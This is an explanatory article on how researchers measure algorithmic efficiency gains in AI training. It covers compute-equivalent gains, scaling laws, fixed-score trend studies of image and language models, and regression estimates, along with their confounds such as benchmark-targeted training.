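# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains in AI: less compute for the same capability, and what causes the saving

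## What an efficiency gain is and how it is expressed

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots and image classifiers by having a computer repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. The amount of calculation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen steeply since the early 2010s. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress, or a gain in algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so efficiency doubles when the required compute halves.

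Algorithmic progress, as people normally measure it, includes better training data as well as better algorithms. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho therefore calls the name "probably a bit of a misnomer" and uses the term software progress instead. He thinks the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls several-fold a year, but the error bars on the estimates he collects range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Much of that spread is due to limited data, and some is due to the studies not all measuring the same thing.

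### Compute, loss and capability

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, which are counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Compute is the number of FLOPs used. Training compute and inference compute are counted separately, and a method can lower one while raising the other.

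Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a standard model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

C = 6ND

operations. Each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition when the model predicts a token, and computing the corrections takes about four operations more. Jared Kaplan and colleagues write the estimate as 6NBS in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), where B is the batch size (the tokens processed between one adjustment and the next), S is the number of adjustments, and B times S is D. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore costs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only part of the network, and then only the active parameters count. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, accordingly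 estimate compute from active parameters multiplied by training steps.

Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a language model it is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some other score, to parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues used a pure power law, L(X) = (X₀/X)^α, and later researchers added a constant for a better fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The constant stands for the part of the text that no model could predict. The best-known law of this form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in the 2022 work usually called Chinchilla:

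L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For the model above, with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.58. With ten times the compute, and still 20 tokens per parameter, it gives 2.32. Because ten times the compute lowers loss so little, a method that lowers it by a quarter of a point can count as a very large saving in compute.

Loss has drawbacks as a yardstick. Its value depends on the dataset and on how the developer cuts text into tokens, and it does not tell anyone whether a model can repair a program. So researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark score has a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat it as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty: a gap of zero gives 50%, and far from that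 point the curve is nearly flat, so a real improvement hardly shows. By fitting many models and benchmarks at once they put all of them on one capability scale, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

K = k log C + b

Here k is the slope, the capability gained each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and b is the height of the line. Better methods can raise k, b, or both.

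### Three claims that are easy to confuse

One claim is that a given capability now takes less compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tested it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) by measuring how much training compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44. This is catch-up progress, because AlexNet had already reached that accuracy.

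A different claim is that a given amount of compute now yields more capability. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although according to Epoch AI both took the same amount of compute to train.

The best models keep getting better, but leading developers have increased their compute and improved their methods at the same time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. A rise in the frontier, meaning the capability of the best models at a given date, is therefore evidence of an efficiency gain only if some of the rise remains after subtracting the part due to extra compute.

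On a graph of performance against investment, a saving at fixed performance moves the curve to the left, and a gain at fixed investment moves it up. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) calls the leftward shift the access effect, because more actors can then reach a given performance, and the upward shift the performance effect. A single improvement produces both, and the slope k converts one into the other. If b rises by Δb and logarithms are to base 10, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 10^(Δb/k). One extra unit of capability is then equivalent to a tenfold saving when k = 1 and a hundredfold saving when k = 0.5. A large saving may therefore reflect a modest improvement on a test where extra compute helps little.

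Reproducing last year's best model with less compute does not show how to build a more capable one next year. The difference between these two achievements is greatest for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without making a higher capability reachable with the same compute budget.

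### The compute-equivalent gain

To compare improvements that show up on different tests, researchers need a common unit, and training compute serves as one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure improvements this way. If a new method outperforms an old one when both train a model with compute C, and the old method would need compute C′ to match the new method's performance, the gain is C′/C. Both methods must make the best use of their compute, or the ratio will partly reflect a badly run baseline.

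A single ratio is enough if the new method helps equally at every size of run. Gundlach and colleagues drop that assumption and define the gain as a function f(C), such that training by the new method with compute C/f(C) matches training by the old method with compute C. The gain is scale-invariant if f is constant and scale-dependent if f changes with C. Sanderson and colleagues make much the same distinction, using the terms compute-independent and compute-dependent. The function does not exist when the old method levels off below the new one's performance, because no finite amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

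Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated reference method. A run of 10^24 FLOP with methods five times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, expresses efficiency gains as a rate: if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for a fixed performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months on an unchanged budget. A doubling every eight months would be a factor of 2.8 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, divides effective compute into effective parameters and effective data. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

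Each of these figures is specific to a particular test. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not mean an improvement is as useful overall as five times the training compute. Access to a calculator may let a model match a much larger one at arithmetic without making it better at anything else, whereas more training compute tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks.

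### A worked example

Suppose the old method has capability K = log10 C, where C is compute in FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability. Method A has K = log10 C + 1, a line parallel to the old one. Method B has K = 1.2 log10 C − 3, a steeper line that crosses the old one at 10^15 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | K, old method | K, method A | K, method B | Old run that matches A | Old run that matches B |
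|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 10 times larger | equal size |
| 10^20 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 10 times larger | 10 times larger |
| 10^25 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 10 times larger | 100 times larger |

Method A gives a tenfold gain at every scale. Method B gives no gain at 10^15, a tenfold gain at 10^20 and a hundredfold gain at 10^25. Below 10^15 it is worse than the old method, so a lab that tested it only on very small runs would reject it. At 10^20 the two new methods give the same gain, so an experiment at that size alone could not tell them apart.

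Now suppose a lab adopts B at 10^20 FLOP and scales its runs up to 10^25 FLOP over five years without changing the method. Its actual compute rises 100,000-fold. Its effective compute, with the old method as reference, rises a millionfold, from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. Dividing the increase in effective compute by the increase in actual compute gives a tenfold increase in measured efficiency, or about 58% per year. This increase comes entirely from the growth in compute.

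If the analyst had used B as the reference, the gain would have been 1 at both the start and the end. Gundlach and colleagues stress that a single sequence of real models can likewise show exponential growth in efficiency against an old baseline and none against a newer one. They also have experimental evidence that some of the most important real improvements resemble B.

The steeper slope also complicates the common practice of dividing an advance between methods and compute, because the split depends on which change is counted first. From an old run at 10^20 to a B run at 10^25, capability rises from 20 to 27. If the method changes first, it contributes one unit and compute contributes six. If compute is scaled up first, it contributes five units and the method contributes two. Both splits are correct. With A, the split is the same in either order.

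The size of a gain can also depend on the direction of the comparison. In a short 2024 essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho asked whether the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance is the same as the compute that 2024 algorithms could save while matching 2020 performance. People often treat the two as one number, and Ho found little experimental evidence on how far they differ. They are equal for method A but not for method B. To match what B does with a budget of 10^20, the old method needs ten times as much compute, but B can match what the old method does with that budget using only 6.8 times less. At 10^25 the figures are 100 and 46. The table measures gains by the size of the new run, as Davidson and colleagues do, whereas f(C) uses the size of the old one, so for method B f equals 10 at 10^21 and 100 at 10^27. The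 two conventions describe the same curves and differ only in which run's compute is on the horizontal axis, but anyone comparing two published gains should check which convention each uses.

### A saving and its cause

A measured compute saving can come from a new algorithm or from other causes. Cunningham and colleagues explain that algorithmic progress can't be observed directly, so researchers typically estimate it as the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not account for. Economists estimate productivity in the same way, as the growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. The remainder includes the effects of anything that was not subtracted, which in AI includes better data.

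Dividing a compute budget differently between model size and training data can save a great deal of compute. Suppose a developer spends 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP training a model with 20 billion parameters on only 10 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.47. With the same architecture and the same kind of text, a model with 1.55 billion parameters trained on 31 billion tokens reaches the same loss with 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP, about a quarter of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues count this rebalancing as an algorithmic improvement because their definition of a training algorithm includes everything except compute. That convention is defensible, though it stretches the everyday meaning of "algorithm".

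The calculated gain also depends on the baseline. Hernandez and Brown broke their factor of 44 into fewer passes over the training images and fewer operations per pass. They noted that the gain would have been 30 if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes, so a factor of about 1.5 depends on how long AlexNet was trained in 2012.

Ho's 2024 essay notes that measured progress also depends on the metric. Progress in predicting text was fairly steady, whereas context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply. Even on a single test, the estimated time for the compute requirement to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending on the accuracy threshold chosen, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's image-classification data. Erdil and Besiroglu responded by fitting a statistical model that in effect averages over thresholds. Ho points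 out that this approach needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Operations, hours and money

A FLOP saving is also different from a faster or cheaper training run. Compute is the number of operations a run uses, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. A chip that works twice as fast halves the time but doesn't change the number of operations. Hernandez and Brown separated the two kinds of gain. Over the years in which the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold, the original pace of Moore's Law, the regular improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain. If developers got the full benefit of both, the cost fell by a factor of about 480, of which only the factor of 44 was algorithmic.

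Some software makes chips do their work faster, which can blur the line between hardware and algorithmic gains. Erdil and Besiroglu mention DeepSpeed, a training library, and Triton, a compiler, as substantial improvements of this sort. Sanderson and colleagues list FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out a central step in language models, among the important efficiency advances. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it cuts time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Its compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOP is therefore 1, which means no saving.

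Sanderson and colleagues derive an efficiency gain of about 11 by comparing the chip time used to train two models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million for comparable or worse performance. The two models were trained on different kinds of chip, so the ratio of chip-hours equals the ratio of FLOP only if both kinds completed the same number of operations per hour. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the difference in chips as a confounding factor.

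With large batches, a developer needs fewer successive steps and can spread each over more chips, so wall-clock time can fall even as total compute rises. Kaplan and colleagues therefore treat minimum compute and the minimum number of steps as separate quantities, the first reached with very small batches and the second with very large ones. Price is an even less direct measure of compute, since the cost of a FLOP depends on electricity, chip supply and the seller's margin as well as on engineering.

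Inference efficiency should be measured separately from training efficiency, because a model that takes half as much compute to run may have taken more to train. Cunningham and colleagues give inference its own efficiency term, which multiplies the compute used to run models just as training efficiency multiplies the compute used to train them.

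## Studies that track the compute needed for a fixed score

The most direct way to measure the fall in training compute is to fix a score on a test and track how much compute models need to reach it. An analyst goes through the models in order of release and keeps the first one to reach the score, then each later one that reaches it with less training compute than the last one kept. The analyst then plots the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line drops by s powers of ten a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 10^s a year and halves every 3.6/s months.

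Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in his essay for Epoch AI. It requires only each model's score, compute and release date, and no theory of how scores depend on compute. But it excludes most models, because it counts only those that reach the score with record-low compute. With only a handful of points, the slope of the fitted line can easily change.

### AlexNet-level accuracy, 2012 to 2019

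The classic case is *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown fixed the mark at AlexNet's own result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: for 79.1% of the pictures, the right label was among the network's five best guesses. For most of the later networks they did not rely on published compute figures. They retrained the networks from open-source code, noted when each first matched AlexNet, and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. OpenAI, where both worked, published the list of record-holders, which looks like this in FLOP:

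| Network | Date | Training compute (10^15 FLOP) | Reduction since AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 270 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 10 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 6 | 44 |

Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Most of the total gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet but only halved the operations per pass.

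The factor of 44 is probably too low for these networks, because designers after 2012 tuned them for the best final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with little compute. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the schedule that reduces the size of training updates often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with hardly any effect on final accuracy. Shrinking ResNet-50, a 2015 network designed for higher accuracy, to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy cut the compute it needed by a further factor of 2.1.

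Hernandez and Brown also found faster gains elsewhere. The Transformer, a translation model, beat a system from three years earlier using 61 times less compute. In the board game Go, the compute needed fell eightfold in a year, and in the video game Dota 2 it fell fivefold in about two months, halving every 25 days. They warned against comparing the two game results with the image trend, because the game results mostly reflect single groups over short periods.

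### The choice of threshold

Epoch AI objected that the estimated contribution of better algorithms depends on the benchmark and the target score, as the tenfold spread in Erdil and Besiroglu's image-classification data illustrates. If the target is easy, early methods can reach it with modestly more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. But early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

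A method's score flattens as compute grows. Reaching a score just below an old method's plateau therefore takes a very large run, which makes any later method with a higher plateau look far more efficient. Developers who set records often work on this flat part of the curve, so a series that starts from a record run may start from an unusually inefficient model.

To check whether their result depended on the accuracy they chose, Hernandez and Brown repeated the exercise at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. The required compute halved every 17 months, compared with every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy. That is reassuring, but the second trend rests on two networks, and the later one belongs to the same family as the network that ends the first trend. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses a statistical model that doesn't depend on a single accuracy level, and estimates that required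 compute halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is compatible with Hernandez and Brown's estimate, mainly because the interval is so wide.

### Language models since 2023

The highest recent headline figure for language models comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed score falls 16-fold or 60-fold per year, depending on the averaging method. The best-known regression estimate, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the initial text-prediction stage of training, is about threefold per year.

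Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He kept the models whose compute estimates Epoch labels "confident" or "likely", corrected some entries he believed were wrong, and set a threshold every five points on the index. A model counts toward every threshold it meets or exceeds.

| Score to reach | Record-holders on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
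|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
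| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7-fold |

The median of these rates is 16-fold, which is a better summary than the headline figure of 60-fold. Scher got the headline figure by averaging the slopes with weights he chose by judgement, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above, and rounding the result up from 57. Much of that average comes from the row for a score of 45. Without that row, the average drops to about 25-fold, while the median hardly changes.

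Even so, the rows are far from independent. The first four lines all start with GPT-4, and five lines end on the same day in September 2025, most likely with the same model. The line for a score of 5 starts with GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index, only because GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model that scores 8.3, has no compute estimate. Starting from a model that scores so far above 5 probably makes that line too steep.

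The median also depends on which compute estimates are used, rising from 13-fold with only the "confident" ones to 70-fold with all available ones. Errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because always picking the model with the lowest estimated compute tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold, largely because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

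As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored higher, and by his estimate took 11 times less compute to train. That is a reduction of more than 45-fold a year, and it can't be due to differences between companies because one developer made both models. However, the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older one. Part of the saving in training compute therefore came from shifting compute from training to use. The same applies to the other reasoning models in the dataset, which Scher scored at their highest effort setting.

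A critic commenting on the post argued that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people believe made up for inefficient methods by using more compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic also thought that a spread from about 1 to tens of thousands showed the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he didn't trust the particular number either. He estimated 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and mainly concluded that threefold is too low for this kind of progress, which the critic accepted.

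Scher and the critic then made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 a model would reach 65 with as little as 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold saving. They still disagreed about how much of such a saving counts as algorithmic progress.

A comparison over a longer period gives a lower rate. On MMLU, gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores higher than GPT-3 (2020), which took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI converted this gap into a compute saving of 2- to 5-fold a year, using the relationship between training compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token. Each token therefore took little compute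 to process, so the model was trained on far more text than GPT-3 with about the same compute.

Measuring over five years reduces the noise considerably, but the estimate still rests on only two models. A 2-fold yearly saving compounds to 32-fold over five years and a 5-fold yearly saving to about 3,000-fold, so even this fairly narrow yearly range leaves the total very uncertain.

### How a few models produce absurd rates

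GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues use this example to warn about their own version of the method. Grok 4 has a similar effect in Scher's data. When he includes models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 becomes the first model on the trend line for a score of 50, and the estimated reduction in compute exceeds a factor of 10^16 a year.

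Converting a short gap into a yearly rate magnifies any difference between the two models, including errors in their estimated compute. Suppose the estimate for the last model on a line is off by a factor of three, and the rate is calculated from only the two end points. Over the seven years of the AlexNet study, the error would change the yearly rate by a factor of 1.17. Over seven months, it would change the rate by a factor of 6.6. Very low rates can be just as uninformative. The 2.1-fold figure for a score of 50 in Scher's table comes from two models released five weeks apart, whose estimated compute differed by about 8%, well within the error of such estimates.

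Even with correct compute figures, the trend can mislead because developers differ in skill and in how they spend their budgets. A line through models from several companies counts those differences as progress over time. For example, the fivefold difference between Grok 4 and the OpenAI model released a month later does not reflect one month of progress. An older model can even be more efficient than newer ones. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on a discussion forum, compares Gopher, a model family from 2021, with Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two families from 2023. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with at most a tenth of the compute. A dataset without Gopher would start the series with a model that needed at least ten times as much compute, and would credit the next efficient model with progress made years earlier.

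Ho and colleagues applied the method to their combined capability scale, using bands of capability instead of a single mark. In each band they selected the first model and every later one that used less compute than its predecessors, and they fitted a line wherever at least three models qualified. The rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10. Each band is 0.3 units wide, which equals a sixfold difference in training compute by their central estimate of how capability grows with compute. A model at the bottom of a band can therefore use less compute than one at the top, and look like an efficiency gain, even when the methods are identical.

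They consider these results less reliable than their main estimate, a regression, and put them in an appendix. Scher doubts that the regression is more reliable, because its crucial slope comes from just 12 models in three Llama families. His criticism of the regression is fair, but it doesn't make the fitted lines more reliable. Medians of 10 and 16 from different capability scales make a rate well above threefold plausible for recent models, although both analyses use Epoch's compute data and many of the same models.

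### Catching up and moving the frontier

All these studies measure catch-up progress, because they can only start tracking a score once some model has reached it. They don't measure frontier progress, which is how much further better methods take the best models for a given growth in compute. Measuring that directly would require scaling up old methods until they matched today's best models. Nobody pays for such runs, so researchers train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

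Catch-up can be faster for several reasons. Once a strong model exists, other developers can train on its outputs, and their compute totals don't include what went into that model. They also know that the goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. The first developer to get there may have used far more compute than necessary, as critics of Scher's study said of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. One critic suggested separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Secrecy about compute makes that difficult. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first point on the line for Grok 3's level, but it has no good public compute estimate. If it used less compute than Grok 3, which Scher considers plausible, the true line is flatter than the one in his data.

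Catch-up figures may also miss most of the progress. AlexNet did what no earlier system had done, but a study that starts from AlexNet doesn't count that advance. Hernandez and Brown thought that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily take a thousand or more times AlphaGo's compute. They concluded that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. This is reasonable, but nobody can observe those earlier savings.

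Hernandez and Brown applied the saving they measured at AlexNet's accuracy to the largest training runs. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 25-fold. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of their work. They assumed that a saving at AlexNet's scale applies equally to runs thousands of times larger.

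### Training for the test

A model can also reach a given score with less compute because its developer prepared it for that kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) examines how much such preparation matters. It includes ordinary practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the training text, or choosing the mix of text by how well trial models do on benchmarks. It does not include cheating by training on the actual test questions.

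"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, split into those released before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report training on data relevant to benchmark tasks. At equal training compute, the newer models beat the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. After this, the newer models' advantage was small and statistically insignificant. When only older models were compared, those given the extra training beat those without it by a margin similar to the original gap.

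The newer models seem to have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without gaining knowledge of the subjects tested. On HellaSwag and on ARC, a set of school science questions, they had no apparent advantage when the test scored the probability a model assigned to each answer. They did have an advantage when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, so memorisation of the questions is unlikely to explain it.

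The extra training took very little compute compared with the original run, so many of the older models could have scored higher with almost no additional compute. A study that tracks a fixed score therefore starts from a poorly prepared model and counts the later preparation as a large saving. The saving is real for someone who only wants multiple-choice questions answered, and by the usual convention better data counts as progress, but anyone who reads the rate as a measure of general ability will overestimate the improvement.

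In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that training aimed at benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent. That looks too mild for MMLU and GSM8K scores up to early 2024, since adjusting for such training removed nearly the whole measured gain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report similar findings on five harder benchmarks. The gpt-oss-20b comparison relies on MMLU alone, so it is directly exposed to this problem. Scher's index averages ten tests, so training for any one of them affects it less, but it leans towards recent benchmarks and tasks in which the model operates software tools. As he acknowledges, hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier, so the older models in his data score poorly partly because they lacked that training.

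## Statistical estimates from hundreds of published models

A regression uses every model with a known score, release date and training inputs, so one unusual model affects the estimate much less than it would in a fixed-score trend, which relies on a few record-holders. But the analyst has to assume a formula that relates score, compute and date.

### How a regression separates time from compute

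The simplest such formula is

score = constant + k log₁₀ C + g t

where C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The slope k is the gain from ten times more compute at a fixed date, and g is the gain from one more year at fixed compute. The compute needed for a given score therefore falls by a factor of 10^(g/k) a year.

Suppose two models from 2020 used 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and the larger one scored a point higher. A 2022 model that used 10^21 FLOP also beat the smaller 2020 model by a point. Then k is 1 point per tenfold increase in compute and g is 0.5 points per year, so the compute needed for a given score falls 3.2-fold a year. If the larger 2020 model were missing from the data and the 2022 model had used 10^22 FLOP, the whole improvement could be explained by newer methods, extra compute or any mixture of the two.

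Real data are close to this second case, because most developers have increased their compute at a similar pace. A regression can work only because some models used unusually much or little compute for their year. The discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about the vision study by Erdil and Besiroglu, includes the remark that more such models would help substantially. Training them for this purpose would not fully solve the problem, since techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, partly because few people try to make them work there.

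Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset of 124 image classifiers for *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Their formula multiplies an S-shaped function of effective compute by an S-shaped function of effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. A year of algorithmic progress raised effective compute about as much as multiplying actual compute by 2.8. This roughly matches their reported nine months for the compute requirement to halve. They found no clear sign that progress also reduced the number of training images needed.

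Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the gains in accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. Such a split depends on which change comes first, as the example of method B showed, so they used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order. Method B contributed one or two of the seven units, depending on the order, so its Shapley value is 1.5. In their data, algorithms explain between 25% and 70% of the gain in accuracy, depending on which two classifiers they compared.

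### The language-model baseline, 2012 to 2023

The threefold yearly rate that Scher considered too low comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They measured performance by loss on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, three standard collections of text. They had all the information the analysis required, including parameter counts and the amount of training data, for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023.

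They took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data become more effective at constant rates:

L = A/(N e^(nt))^α + B/(D e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, N e^(nt) is the effective number of parameters, and D e^(dt) is the effective amount of data. If n is 0.7, for example, the number of parameters a developer needs for the same result roughly halves each year. The constants A and B differ between the test collections, but the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all three. The formula leaves out Chinchilla's constant for unpredictable text because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that adding the constant makes little difference to the halving time.

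As explained earlier, the rates n and d add together, so the compute needed halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. The fitted exponents are 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data. The rates come to about 0.06 for n and 0.9 for d, so required compute falls about 2.6-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to many resampled versions of the data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

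The two rates are weak evidence about the source of the progress, although taken literally they mean that almost all of it came from using data better. Neither rate is statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, and across the resampled fits one tends to rise when the other falls, so only their sum is reasonably stable. The formula also cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

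The choice of formula adds uncertainty. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The ten best versions give a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This wider interval is the better guide because nobody knows which formula is right. Some versions let the exponents change over time, which would make gains depend on scale, and they predicted the omitted models almost as well. So the data can't show whether the gains grow with compute. Later experiments address that question directly.

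Other checks left the central result much the same. Adjusting for vocabulary size, which affects loss per token, gave a halving time of 8.0 months. Three fixed-score trends gave halving times of 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months. Context length could matter more. Rough calculations suggest that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. The main formula does not control for context length, so some of the measured progress may come from models processing more text at once. Counting that as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, since new algorithms helped make long contexts practical.

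### Scaling and algorithms as shares of progress

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Over the same years, actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, growth in actual compute accounts for a little under 60% of that rise.

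The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data. A constant yearly rate also can't capture savings that change with model size. They warn that new methods may give little benefit at small scale, and they calculate that switching from the older scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla's reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 (2019), but by a factor of four for one the size of PaLM (2022).

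They also used Shapley values to divide the reduction in perplexity, a measure that rises exponentially with loss. Scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The share depends strongly on the period:

| Comparison | Scaling of parameters and data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
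| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

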